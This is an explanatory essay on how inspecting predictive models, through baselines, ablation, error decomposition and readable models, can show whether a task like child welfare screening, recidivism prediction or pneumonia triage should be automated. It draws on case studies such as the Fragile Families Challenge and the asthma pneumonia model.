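# Using Model Inspection to Decide That a Task Should Not Be Automated

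## What inspecting a model means and what it can say about a task

Model inspection means examining what a predictive model has learned and how it behaves, beyond its overall accuracy score. Engineers mostly inspect models to repair them, and auditors to check them. Occasionally, the people who built a model conclude from an inspection that no model should do the job, and they leave it to doctors, judges, caseworkers or recruiters. Whether that conclusion follows from the inspection depends on the source of the fault they found, and establishing the source is usually harder than establishing that there is a fault.

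A predictive model is fitted to records of past cases and turns facts about a new case, called inputs, into a score. The target is the recorded outcome that developers train the model to predict, and the threshold is the score above which the system flags a case. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) lists what the developer wants to predict, the target and the resulting decision for each of eight systems in use. One is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which helps a Pennsylvania county decide whether to investigate a family for child maltreatment. No database records maltreatment itself, so the tool's target is placement in foster care, or repeated referrals, within two years. This target is a proxy, a recorded quantity that stands in for what people care about.

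Scoring a model requires only its predictions and the true outcomes. Lipton (2016) infers in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that anyone who asks for more than the score must want something it leaves out, typically because success on test data does not match what matters in real use. Two models that give the same answers for different reasons also get the same score. One may rely on a robust pattern and the other on a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the target in the training data but fails where people will use the model. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that this difference may stay hidden until the model fails in use.

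### Ways of inspecting a model

The most direct way to inspect a model is to read it. This is possible when the model is transparent, meaning that a person can read its full workings, as with a short list of rules or a sum of plotted curves. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin describes three rules that predict re-arrest using only age and number of past crimes. They are as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use and that needs more than 130 factors. But a transparent model can still be misread. Lipton notes that in a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the inputs also cover old age, infancy and weak immunity.

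People often interpret an opaque model using a post hoc explanation, an account of the model's output that a separate method produces after training. Many of these methods estimate how much each input pushed a prediction up or down. Rudin objects that the account can never match the model everywhere, because if it did, it would be the model. Journalists at ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a linear model that included race and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race except through its correlation with age and criminal history.

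Ablation means removing an input or component and measuring how much performance changes. A small drop suggests that the model did not need the missing part, or that another input carries the same information. Testing on subgroups and at new sites breaks down the overall score and is the usual way to catch a shortcut. Developers can also train a second model independently and check whether it agrees with the first about the same people, such as loan applicants.

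With neural networks, researchers can go further and examine internal features, the patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable concepts. A small classifier trained on that activity can show that the network contains a piece of information. To show that the network uses it, researchers have to intervene, for example by switching the feature off. Barez and colleagues say this kind of analysis supports the strongest claims about how a model works, but takes a lot of resources and is often incomplete.

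### What the scores measure

Four quantities recur in every case of this kind, and an example shows how they interact. Suppose the outcome occurs in 2% of 10,000 cases (the base rate), and the model flags 80% of the cases it should (its recall) but also wrongly flags 10% of the negatives.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome occurs | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Outcome does not occur | 980 | 8,820 | 9,800 |
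| Total | 1,140 | 8,860 | 10,000 |

Precision is the share of the model's flags that are correct. Here it is 160 out of 1,140, or 14%. The model is right in about 90% of all cases, but a model that flagged nobody would be right in about 98%.

Precision changes with the base rate even when the model stays the same. If the base rate fell to 0.2% and nothing else changed, the model would make 16 correct flags and 998 wrong ones, and its precision would fall below 2%. Base rates do drop this much in practice. Wang and colleagues describe a pretrial risk tool used in some US jurisdictions where the base rate of violent reoffending is less than a tenth of the rate in the tool's training data.

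Whether 14% is good enough depends on the consequences of the errors, not on the arithmetic alone. Six wasted phone calls for each useful one may be well worth making, but most people would consider it monstrous to detain six people needlessly for each justified detention.

The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. It needs no threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing models, but it measures only how well a model orders cases, not whether its predicted risks are accurate. Sontag gives an example in *Interpretability of machine learning models*, a lecture at MIT. The Framingham score, which estimates the risk of heart disease, is based on data from a group of whom 99% were of European descent. When researchers applied it to a large Chinese population, it ranked people fairly well, with an AUC of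 0.705 for men and 0.742 for women, and a model fitted to the local data did only slightly better. But for the tenth of men whom the score placed at highest risk, it predicted a rate of 20%, and the actual rate was 3%.

A single figure can also mislead about systems already in use. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites outside tests of a sepsis warning model from the hospital software company Epic. The model missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all hospitalised patients.

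### Where the fault lies

Inspection may reveal a problem, such as poor precision at one site or a pneumonia model that treats asthma as a sign of lower risk. The fault may lie in the model, the data, the target or the task. Only a fault in the task supports leaving the task to people. Someone who concludes that a task cannot be automated because one model is bad has skipped the repairs that the other faults call for.

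Deciding whether a model is to blame for poor results requires comparing it with other models trained on the same records. If a different method does well, the first was a poor choice. If every method stalls at about the same level, the data may be at fault, but this is not yet evidence against the task. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results exposed errors in the records and false assumptions about how they had arisen. Reprocessing the data then brought significant gains, so the level the algorithms had first reached was not the limit of what could be predicted.

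Showing that the data is at fault requires better data, or at least a test on different data. For example, when researchers kept the Framingham score's weights but substituted the average risk factors and disease rates of the Chinese population, the largest gap between predicted and actual rates among men fell from 17 percentage points to 1.5. Often the records cover the wrong people. Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, give the example of a lender, who learns about repayment only from applicants who received loans. A model can look sound when tested on those borrowers but fail when used on all applicants.

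Collecting more data of the same kind does not fix a fault in the target. More arrest records make a model better at predicting arrests, and if police arrest some groups more readily than others for the same conduct, the model learns that pattern too. Developers need to look for a second target. Coston and colleagues suggest asking what question the decision-maker would put to an oracle, then comparing the answer with the recorded outcomes. For a child welfare hotline, the question might be whether the child will suffer harm or neglect in the next year. The records contain later referrals to the hotline, but these can occur without any harm, and harm does not always lead to a referral. They also contain removals from home, but only for reports that the agency investigates. If a recorded outcome comes close to the oracle's answer, developers can switch to it. If none does, and no one can say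 how to collect one, that suggests the fault is in the task.

In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) distinguish tasks that are impossible in themselves from failures of engineering. Their clearest example is inferring criminality from a person's face, which researchers at Harrisburg University claimed in 2020 that they could do without racial bias. There is no plausible connection between a face and criminality, so a larger dataset or a better network would not help. Few tasks are this hopeless. Raji and colleagues concede that arguments against a whole task sometimes rest on contested philosophical or moral claims, and may need support from evidence of more ordinary failures.

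A fault in the task is not enough to rule out automating it, because the alternative has faults too. Liu and colleagues use the term "bureaucratic counterfactual" for what an organisation would do without a model. In pretrial release, that is the judge's own discretion. In the allocation of housing vouchers, it is a set of priority categories that mix several aims, including local ties, health needs and old ideas about the deserving poor. A model with 14% precision may still do better than a caseworker with 8%. The case for leaving a task to people therefore needs a comparison with current practice on outcomes that matter to the people affected. Good prediction is not enough to justify automation either. An observational study of Wisconsin's early warning system for school dropout suggested that it had little or no effect on student success.

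No one can try every model, dataset and target, so this process of elimination always stops early and leaves some doubt. Wang and colleagues put the burden of proof on the developer. They hold that any system that predicts a person's future and acts on the prediction is illegitimate by default, unless its developer explains how it avoids seven recurring flaws. Ordinary practice tends to start from the opposite default. Coston and colleagues observe that a checklist of steps to complete before release is already based on the assumption that there will be a release. The choice of default matters most where the evidence is thin, as it is in many real cases.

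### Grounds for not automating, and what can follow

Failed attempts alone are weak evidence that a task should not be automated. The case is stronger when there is a reason to expect the next attempt to fail too, and inspection can reveal three such reasons. First, there may be no stable signal, because the inputs carry little information about the target or because the relation between them changes across places and years. Second, the task may be underspecified, meaning that the data or instructions fit several solutions that behave differently in use, and nothing in the training process selects the right one. Third, the task may depend on disputed values. An employer wants hiring to be productive, ethical and lawful, but a model has to be trained to optimize a single quantity. Someone must decide how much weight each goal gets, and people who disagree about the weights cannot settle the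 question from the records.

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) explain why inspection could help with problems like these. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, they argue that the need for interpretability comes from incompleteness in how people have formulated a problem. They distinguish this from uncertainty, which engineers can quantify and reason with, as when they estimate a missile's position. A formulation is incomplete when it leaves out something that matters. A notion of fairness may be too abstract to encode, a list of failure scenarios may be impossible to finish, or an objective may only approximate the real one, as when a clinical system optimises cholesterol and ignores whether patients will keep taking the drug. They add that some systems, such as those that sort mail by postal code, need no explanation because mistakes have minor consequences or because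 long use has shown them to be reliable.

The distinction fits the three grounds fairly well. A weak signal is mostly uncertainty, which honest testing on new cases will reveal without inspection of the model. Underspecification and disputed values are forms of incompleteness, which a good test score can conceal. But Doshi-Velez and Kim claim only that explanations help make such gaps visible. Someone who sees a gap may still be able to fill it by writing down the missing constraint or settling the disputed trade-off through a legitimate procedure.

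After inspecting a model, people may do one of three things. They may reject the model, as Amazon did with an experimental hiring tool, which still allows another model to do the same job. They may redefine the task, for example by choosing a new target or by using the model only in cases where its errors do little harm. Or they may decide not to automate the task.

Reports of "scrapped" systems include some that were only changed or moved. Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, define abandonment as an organisation's decision to stop building or using a system, and they had to discard many cases that didn't meet this definition. HireVue, which sells software for screening job applicants, removed facial analysis from its algorithm but kept the algorithm. Uber suspended its self-driving vehicles in Tempe but kept running them in Pittsburgh.

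A team can also stop a project altogether without ruling out automating the task later. One practitioner in Chappidi and Singh's survey had dropped a system for identifying high-risk labour operations at sea because confirmed cases to use as a target were so hard to obtain. The practitioner named two possible proxies, news reports and a list of vessels known for illegal fishing, and said the organisation might return to the project if it could work closely with front-line groups.

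## Testing whether the data contain anything to predict

A team with plenty of confirmed cases can still find that its inputs carry almost no information about the target. If so, a better model will not help, and the team has a good reason to stop. But a poor score on new cases can come from either a missing signal or a badly built model. A few routine tests help to tell these apart and can make it very plausible that there is no signal, though they cannot prove it.

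### Baselines, learning curves and ablation

The simplest test compares the model with a prediction that ignores the inputs, such as the average outcome or the same answer for everybody. Some scores that look respectable are only slightly better than this baseline. Lima Neto, Bailiss and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Early Help Referrals for Local Authorities with Machine Learning and Bias Analysis*, trained models on 14,360 records from Leicestershire County Council to identify young people who need Early Help, a service for families whose problems fall short of child protection. On new cases the model had a recall of 0.83 and a precision of 0.38. But 33% of the young people in the data received this support, so flagging everyone would have given a precision of 0.33 and missed no one. The model had to flag about 72% of them to reach its recall. Its AUC was 0.63, so the records, which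 mostly concern schooling, contain some signal, but it is too weak to narrow the search much.

The next comparison is with a very simple model. *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) makes this comparison for COMPAS, a risk tool used in US courts. It uses records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, where police re-arrested about 45% within two years, so predicting that no one will be re-arrested is right about 55% of the time. COMPAS was right about 65% of the time. A linear model with only two inputs, age and number of previous convictions, was right about 67% of the time, and a more flexible model with seven inputs did no better. COMPAS therefore does pick up a signal, but apparently one that those two inputs already contain. This is a strong argument against buying COMPAS, but it does little to show that courts shouldn't predict re-arrest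 with any model, because they could use the two inputs instead.

Developers can try other methods to see whether the first was a poor choice. They can also retrain one model on larger and larger samples and plot its score against sample size. If this learning curve is still rising, it suggests that more cases would help, while a flat curve suggests that more cases of the same kind would not.

Ablation instead takes data out. HireVue, the hiring-software company that dropped facial analysis but kept the rest of its algorithm, reported that non-verbal data from video interviews added about 0.25% to the algorithm's predictive power, and about 4% in customer-facing roles. These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how predictive power was measured and on which test cases. Even at face value, they show only that non-verbal data added little to what the other inputs already supplied,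 not how well those inputs predict job performance.

### Noise, bias and variance

A standard identity in statistics separates three sources of a poor score. Take all the people who share the same inputs, x. Let Y be the outcome for one of them, and let f(x) be the prediction of a model trained on a random sample of past cases. Averaging over people and over possible training samples gives:

E[(Y − f(x))²] = Var(Y | x) + (E[f(x)] − E[Y | x])² + Var(f(x))

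The first term is noise. People with identical inputs have different outcomes, so a single prediction cannot be right for all of them. The second term is the square of the bias, which is the gap between the model's average prediction and the true average for the group. A model that fits a straight line to a curved relationship is biased in this sense. The third term is variance, which is how much the prediction would change if developers trained the model on a different sample.

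Suppose children with identical records later have grades that average 3.0, with a standard deviation of 0.6. Models trained on different samples predict 2.8 for them on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The expected squared error is 0.36 + 0.04 + 0.09, or 0.49. Improving the model could remove at most 0.13 of that.

*The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2024) calls the noise "irreducible error" and groups bias and variance together as "learning error". The advice to "get more data" is ambiguous because it doesn't specify which of these errors the data should reduce.

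| Change | Noise | Learning error |
|---|---|---|
| More cases | Stays the same | Falls |
| More inputs | Falls | May rise |
| More of both | May fall | May rise or fall |
| A different method | Stays the same | May rise or fall |

Adding inputs can make predictions worse because the number of possible combinations grows so fast. The survey that Lundberg and colleagues studied has 12,942 variables. Even if each were a yes-or-no question, there would be far more possible sets of answers than people who have ever lived, so no dataset could show what usually happens to people with each set. The term "irreducible" is also slightly misleading, because the noise is irreducible only while the inputs stay fixed. Adding one good question may make part of it predictable.

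The failure of models to predict an outcome never proves that there is no signal. A common score is R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the model's squared error to the squared error of always predicting the average. Perfect predictions score 1, and always predicting the average scores 0. Any set of inputs has a highest possible R², which a model with no learning error would reach. Real models have learning error on top of the noise, so they score at or below this ceiling. The best score so far is therefore only a lower bound on how well those inputs can predict the outcome.

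A whole set of reasonable models can fall far below the ceiling. Suppose people answer thirty yes-or-no questions by flipping coins, and the target is whether the number of yeses is odd. The answers determine the target completely, so the ceiling is 1. But knowing twenty-nine or fewer of the answers doesn't help predict it, and standard methods trained on a few thousand cases would score about 0. A method designed to find odd-and-even rules would get every case right after a few dozen examples.

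Few things in social life are likely to work like this, so repeated failure by capable people is still evidence. That evidence is stronger when many people have tried, using different methods and rich inputs.

### The Fragile Families Challenge

The best-known attempt of this kind used a study that has followed thousands of children born in large US cities around 2000. Researchers surveyed the families at the child's birth and at ages 1, 3, 5, 9 and 15. They also interviewed teachers, tested the children and visited their homes. In 2017, before other researchers received the age-15 data, the organisers used them for a contest. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the result.

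Each of 160 teams received the 12,942 earlier variables on 4,242 families and six age-15 outcomes for half of the families, and had to predict the outcomes for the other half. The outcomes were the child's grades, the child's perseverance, eviction, material hardship, and the main caregiver's job loss and participation in job training. The task was easier than real forecasting, where nobody's outcome is known yet, because the teams could learn from the age-15 outcomes of other families.

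The best R² was about 0.2 for material hardship and grades, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) gives 0.23 for hardship, 0.19 for grades and 0.03 for job loss. The organisers also prepared a baseline with four variables chosen by an expert. Three described the mother at the child's birth (race or ethnicity, marital status and education), and the fourth was the same outcome, or something close to it, at age 9. The winning models were only somewhat better than this baseline, and many submissions were worse.

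Low values of R² need careful interpretation when the outcome is binary. Eviction happened to 6% of the training families and job loss to 21%, and *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach for quantifying predictive accuracy with binary outcomes* warns that such differences make the scores hard to compare across outcomes. But the pattern of errors is discouraging under any scoring method. For eviction, job loss and job training, the errors were small for families that did not experience the event and large for those that did, which are the families a social programme would want to find.

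The teams used very different methods but made much the same predictions. Even the two most divergent submissions were closer to each other than the best one was to the truth. Combining submissions brought no substantial improvement, and the same families were hard for every team. This agreement makes it less likely that a bad choice of method caused the error. The remaining error could still be learning error that the models share, rather than noise, because all the teams learned from the same 2,121 families, and a peculiarity of that sample could mislead every method in the same way.

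Salganik and colleagues therefore claim only that prediction has practical limits in some settings, and note that other outcomes, shorter gaps in time or different data might give better results. They advise policymakers to find out first how accurate predictions can be in their own setting, and whether a complex model beats a simple one or an expert.

To learn what the models had missed, Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families, deliberately including many children whose grades were far above or below the winning model's prediction. Sometimes the prediction was wrong because of something that happened after the last survey. A girl they call Bella had a settled childhood until her father died unexpectedly and her mother became depressed. A boy they call Charles had a predicted average of 3.15 and got 1.75. He attended online school that term from the basement, where he often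 played video games. His grades recovered after his mother moved him back upstairs.

Other causes were already present at age 9, but the survey had missed them or recorded them too coarsely. An elderly neighbour got one girl, Lola, ready for school each morning while her mother was involved in illegal activities, and no survey variable recorded this. Another girl, Hennessey, had answered on the survey that she was "not very close" to her mother, which was the lowest answer available and put her in the same group as children with much milder troubles at home. Her predicted average was 2.71, and her actual average was 1.25.

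People readily find causes once they know the outcome, so the interviews cannot show that these events changed the grades. The researchers reduced one risk by not telling the lead interviewer the prediction or the real grade. Perhaps most usefully, the interviews revealed no small set of extra questions that would have made the predictions much better, and the missing information was different in each family. The researchers expect most predictions of life outcomes from long-running surveys to be poor, with two likely exceptions: outcomes that closely follow their own earlier values, and predictions over very short periods, such as a day. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) likewise suggests that the six-year gap may have been the problem, since machine learning works best when the future resembles the past.

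### Children's social care in England

Nobody had proposed using the Fragile Families models on real families. But some English councils were already trying out predictive models in children's services when the research centre What Works for Children's Social Care tested the idea with four local authorities. Practitioners in each authority chose two outcomes to predict. One was whether a child whose case had ended in "no further action" would come back to the council's attention within twelve months and then go on to a child protection plan or into care.

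CYP Now's *Machine learning in children's services* (2021) summarises the study. Before the analysis, the researchers decided that a model would count as a success if its average precision was above 0.65. Average precision summarises a model's precision across all thresholds, and a model that ranks children at random scores roughly the base rate. For seven of the eight outcomes the base rate was between 2% and 7%, so 0.65 was at least nine times the score expected by chance. The researchers still considered 0.65 lower than they would want for a model in real use.

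No model passed. CYP Now reports 24 models, but Community Care's *‘No evidence’ machine learning works well in children’s social care, study finds* describes four versions for each of the eight outcomes, which would make 32. The versions differed in whether they used the text of social workers' reports and whether they learned only from earlier cases, as a model in real use would have to. On average, the models missed four out of five children at risk, and six out of ten of their flags were wrong.

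These two averages are easier to judge alongside a base rate. In a group of 1,000 children of whom 50 are at risk, a model with this record would flag 25 children, 10 of them correctly, and miss 40 who are at risk. Its precision of 40% is eight times the base rate. In Leicestershire, almost the same precision was barely better than flagging everyone, because a third of the young people there were positive cases. The social care models did better than guessing, so the data contained a signal, but the models were still far too weak to use. The researchers were particularly worried that a reassuring score might discourage a social worker from following up a valid concern.

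Ten of the models had an AUC above 0.65, but the same number means less on this scale because guessing already gives an AUC of 0.5. When there are nineteen children not at risk for each one at risk, a model can reach 0.65 and still put mostly false alarms at the top of its list. The researchers called these results an "easy win", since they came largely from recognising the many children who were not at risk. If the researchers had been free to choose their measure afterwards, they could have reported ten working models from the same results. This is the main reason to fix the measure and threshold in advance, even if the exact threshold is a matter of judgement.

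The study also included tests of whether more data would improve the models. For just over half of them, more cases might have improved performance, but adding older ones was unlikely to. A single council could therefore get useful extra cases only by waiting or by pooling records with others. Adding text from the reports improved some models and made others worse. Michael Sanders, a co-author, had expected text to help, having found a benefit in an earlier study of a single borough. Sanders thought text was especially vulnerable to changes in computer systems, working practices and staff.

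Xantura, a company that sells predictive systems to councils, objected that the study's models were missing data. If so, much of the error counted as noise came from the choice of inputs, and the study cannot rule this out. Some later work is consistent with the objection. *Machine learning for prediction of childhood mental health problems in social care* (2025) reports an AUC of 0.75 and that linking different sets of routine records can improve predictions in social care. But it predicts a different outcome, and an AUC alone does not show how many flags would be wrong. Anyone with better data can settle the matter by publishing scores on new cases. Sanders told Community Care that the burden of doing so now lay with those who say prediction works. Hackney council had commissioned a system from Xantura but had already dropped it in 2019 because it did not "realise the expected benefits".

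The researchers therefore rejected only their own models. They linked their result to that of the 160 teams, and Rights for Children's *Bad decisions* quotes their conclusion that good prediction in this field is "very challenging", though they did not call it impossible. Jenny Coles, president of the Association of Directors of Children's Services (ADCS), also said in ADCS's *Comment* that the study had not asked whether such models could ever work. She thought the approach might deserve further exploration if it could help councils to support families earlier.

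### The community tension project

A team can also look for a signal before it builds any model, and end the project at that point. The data lab of West Midlands Police, the force that covers Birmingham, did this with reports of "community tension", which are intelligence logs about friction in particular communities. The lab wanted to know whether the reports could predict violence in the same places. David Parrot presented the outcome to an ethics committee on 1 July 2020, and the minutes, West Midlands PCC's *Ethics Committee* (2020), give an unusually frank account of the unsuccessful project.

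The number of tension reports had stayed fairly stable while violence increased. The lab tried various ways of linking the reports with recorded crimes. It concluded that it could not predict violence from the reports "with any meaningful degree of accuracy" and could not build a model at that time.

The committee wanted to know what had gone wrong. It asked whether the reports were now too unreliable to feed into other models, and Parrot said there was no particular concern about their reliability. It also asked whether better neighbourhood policing would produce better reports. Samantha Todd, also of the lab, replied that the reports draw on other forces and national information as well as local officers. Parrot added that better policing might improve the intelligence, but that the information might be too diffuse to use in a model. It could still have a role in later work, for example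 as a count of reports over time.

Someone then asked whether there was no link at all between tension and violence. Parrot agreed that the idea was worth revisiting, but said that in this attempt "the signal just isn't there to link the two". The committee gave no advice because the lab had discontinued the project, and it commended the lab for being willing to drop a flawed project.

The lab's caution was justified. A count that stays flat cannot explain a rise in violence over time, though the reports might still distinguish one neighbourhood from another, or be useful only when combined with something else. The minutes do not give scores or list the methods, so an outsider cannot judge how thorough the search was. The lab also lost little by giving up these inputs, because it had other ways to try to predict violence. At the same meeting it presented two projects to forecast knife crime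 and serious violence from the times and places of past incidents.

### Attempts in 2025 and 2026

Some of these poor scores might have been due to the methods available in 2017, which have improved a great deal since. A much larger search of the Fragile Families data has since brought no improvement, but it did not use the newest methods. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds...*, used the same survey to predict 484 age-15 outcomes instead of six. They spent hundreds of hours preparing the data and trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome. With so many models, the best score on any set of test cases is partly luck, so they chose the best models on one part of the data and scored them on another.

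Most outcomes were hard to predict, though some were much easier than others. Even for the easiest ones, the winning models typically did little better than a very simple procedure. They performed about as well as the best teams in 2017.

The search was less exhaustive than it looks from the number of models. Cantrell and colleagues used only methods that were common in established software when they began. Each model used at most 50 inputs, which the software picked by how strongly each one was related to the outcome on its own. That step could easily drop an input that matters only in combination with others, like the answers in the coin-flipping example.

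*Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest that tested language models and much larger datasets. In it, 147 researchers tried to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child within three years. Some used a survey of about 1,400 people, and others used government registers with a training set of about 4 million. The contest used the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is high only when both are high.

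The best register model, a collection of decision trees, scored 0.59 using a long-established method. A language model trained further on life histories written as text scored 0.57, as did a neural network designed for sequences of life events. Adding training cases beyond about 100,000 people made hardly any difference. The top five register models all missed the same 21% of the people who had a child.

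The best survey model scored 0.76, despite having a tiny fraction of the cases. Part of the gap came from births being more common in the survey sample, but the survey model also had the smaller error when both models predicted for the same people. Its advantage seems to have come largely from a question about whether and when people intend to have children, which no register contains. A model with that question alone scored 0.64, and most submissions did not beat it. When the organisers removed the question from two strong models, performance dropped substantially, even with thousands of other variables available.

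Sivak and colleagues then estimated an upper limit on the achievable score, which failed models cannot provide. They simulated a population in which having a child depends on age, partnership, intentions and biological chance. Chance affected the month of conception, whether the pregnancy survived and whether contraception failed. A model given everything except the chance events would score between 0.86 and 0.94 on the survey task, depending on how many births result from failed contraception. The true limit could be lower, because the simulation leaves out every other kind of luck, such as meeting a partner or losing a job. Still, the best real score, 0.76, is below even the bottom of that range, so biological chance does not account for all the remaining error.

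The improvements in scores came from new inputs. Wolfram (2025), in *Large language models predict cognition and education close to or better than...*, used a study of people born in Britain in 1958, who at age 11 had written short essays imagining their lives at 25. Wolfram used a language model to turn each essay into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then used those numbers to predict how much education the writers had by age 33. The essays gave an R² of 0.26. A model using family background variables, loosely similar to the Fragile Families baseline, reached 0.18 or 0.19. Combining the essays with teachers' assessments and genetic data raised the R² to 0.38.

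This is a real improvement, about double the background model's result, but it concerns a different outcome in a different country and generation. It also owes less to progress in language models than the title suggests, since replacing the text representations with ones from a newer OpenAI model made almost no difference to the results. The teachers' ratings of their pupils at age 11 were the best single source of information, ahead of the essays and the genes, and reached 0.29.

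## The pneumonia model that made asthma look protective

A model can also be dangerous when the signal is strong. In the 1990s, researchers in Pittsburgh trained models that predicted deaths from pneumonia well, partly by treating asthma as a sign of lower risk. Patients with asthma did die less often in the records, but a hospital that sent them home for that reason would have put their lives at risk. The story is now a familiar argument for inspecting models, but fewer people know that the team rejected only one kind of model and carried on with the task.

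### Sending low-risk patients home

The project's doctors and computer scientists, from the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University, wanted to find pneumonia patients who could safely be treated at home, because hospital treatment cost 18 to 28 times as much. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) describes the main dataset. It covers 14,199 adults admitted with pneumonia to 78 US hospitals and includes no patients treated at home. It has 46 features for each patient, such as age, existing illnesses, blood tests and chest X-ray findings. Of these patients, 10.86% died.

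The project's doctors wanted a model in which only about 1% of the patients labeled "low risk" died. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, by Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), shows that overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether a model meets this limit. They used a program to learn different sets of if-then rules and tested them on 4,352 patients. The most accurate set classified about 90% of the patients correctly, but it called nearly everyone low risk, including 422 patients who died. A set that met the doctors' limit called 35% of the patients low risk, and 15 of those 1,521 died. Its accuracy was only 45% because it put most of the survivors in the high-risk group.

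The team also trained neural networks, logistic regression (a weighted sum of the inputs, converted to a probability) and several other kinds of model. The neural networks were the most accurate. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) looks back on the project and reports that the neural networks' AUC was about 0.02 higher than logistic regression's on the main dataset. On another dataset, the neural networks had an AUC of 0.86 and logistic regression had 0.77.

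The wider gap probably overstates what the team would lose by choosing a readable model. It comes from *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, in which Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005) used records of 2,287 patients, some of whom had stayed at home. Logistic regression reached an AUC of 0.83 when trained on 800 cases, but only 0.77 when trained on all 1,601 training cases. They suspect that their method of selecting its inputs caused the drop. A set of 35 rules trained on the same 1,601 cases reached 0.85. In the 1997 comparison, the error rates of all eight models on the main dataset were within one percentage point of each other.

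### Why the pattern was true

In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana (2017), who had trained the neural networks, describes how the team found the fault. The rule learner produced a rule that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia. At the next project meeting, the team asked the doctors, who considered asthma a serious risk factor but thought the pattern was probably real. People with asthma watch their breathing and seek help early, and hospitals probably admitted them at once, sometimes straight to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that patients with asthma died less often than other patients.

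This explanation is plausible, but it is a recollection of what some doctors thought likely. The 2015 paper states more firmly that patients with asthma usually went directly to intensive care, but it gives no figures. The team's papers from 1995, 1997 and 2005 do not mention the asthma rule. Doctors may also have admitted people with asthma as a precaution, even when their pneumonia was mild, which would make the asthmatic patients in a dataset of hospital patients less ill than the rest.

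An invented example shows how treatment can make a higher-risk group look safer. Suppose that with ordinary care, 20% of pneumonia patients with asthma and 12% of those without it die. Intensive care cuts both risks by three quarters, to 5% and 3%. Doctors give it to 90% of the patients with asthma and 10% of the others.

| | With asthma | Without asthma |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 45 deaths among 900 (5%) | 3 deaths among 100 (3%) |
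| Ordinary care | 20 deaths among 100 (20%) | 108 deaths among 900 (12%) |
| All patients | 65 deaths among 1,000 (6.5%) | 111 deaths among 1,000 (11.1%) |

Asthma raises the risk of death at each level of care, but a model without data on who received which care reflects only the bottom row. If the hospital gave ordinary care to everyone with asthma because the model predicted low risk, deaths among them would rise from 65 to 200.

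Testing the model on new patients from the same hospitals would not reveal the problem. Those patients would receive the same care, so the pattern would hold for them too, and a model that used it would score better than one that did not. The asthma pattern fails when doctors act on it, unlike the shortcuts that models find in medical images, which often fail as soon as the model moves to another hospital.

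### Reading the curves

Caruana and colleagues returned to the main dataset in 2015 with a kind of transparent model that was accurate enough to compete with opaque ones. A generalised additive model gives each input its own curve and adds up the results. Their version, which they call GA2M, also includes terms for some pairs of inputs:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here y is 1 if the patient died and 0 otherwise, so E[y] is the probability of death, p. The function g converts p to log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). The constant β₀ sets the baseline, each fⱼ is the curve for one input, and each fᵢⱼ is a surface for a pair of inputs, which a reader can view as a heat map. The software fits the single curves first, then looks for pairs that explain some of the remaining error. For pneumonia it kept 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs, giving the model 56 terms in all.

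A doctor reads a curve by finding the patient's value on the horizontal axis and the matching risk score on the vertical axis. A positive score raises the predicted risk and a negative score lowers it. The age curve stays at about −0.25 until age 50 and reaches about +0.35 at 85. If the baseline risk were 10% (−2.2 in log odds) and every other term were zero, the predicted risk would be about 8% for a 40-year-old and 14% for an 86-year-old. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least one point, and one point alone would raise the 10% baseline risk to about 23%.

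The GA2M's readability did not make it less accurate. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.854 for the version without pairs, 0.849 and 0.846 for two opaque methods based on decision trees, and 0.843 for logistic regression. The differences are small, and the comparison did not include a neural network, though Caruana says the new model was as accurate as the best ones from the 1990s.

The asthma term was negative, consistent with the old rule. The terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain were also negative, and Caruana later added heart disease to the list. The researchers suspected the same cause in each case, since these patients may also get earlier and more aggressive care. Nobody had noticed the patterns for chest pain and heart disease in the 1990s because the rule learner had produced no similar rules about them.

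Other curves revealed problems with the records. The company that compiled the data entered a zero both when a measurement was normal and when it was missing. Blood urea nitrogen, a measure linked to kidney function, had a low risk score at zero, which suggests that doctors tended not to order the test for patients who looked well. The model was using that unrecorded judgement, and the score would lose its meaning if a hospital began testing everyone. For heart rate, 91% of patients had a zero. The curve continues between 40 and 120, the range that includes nearly all healthy adults, even though no patient had a recorded value there.

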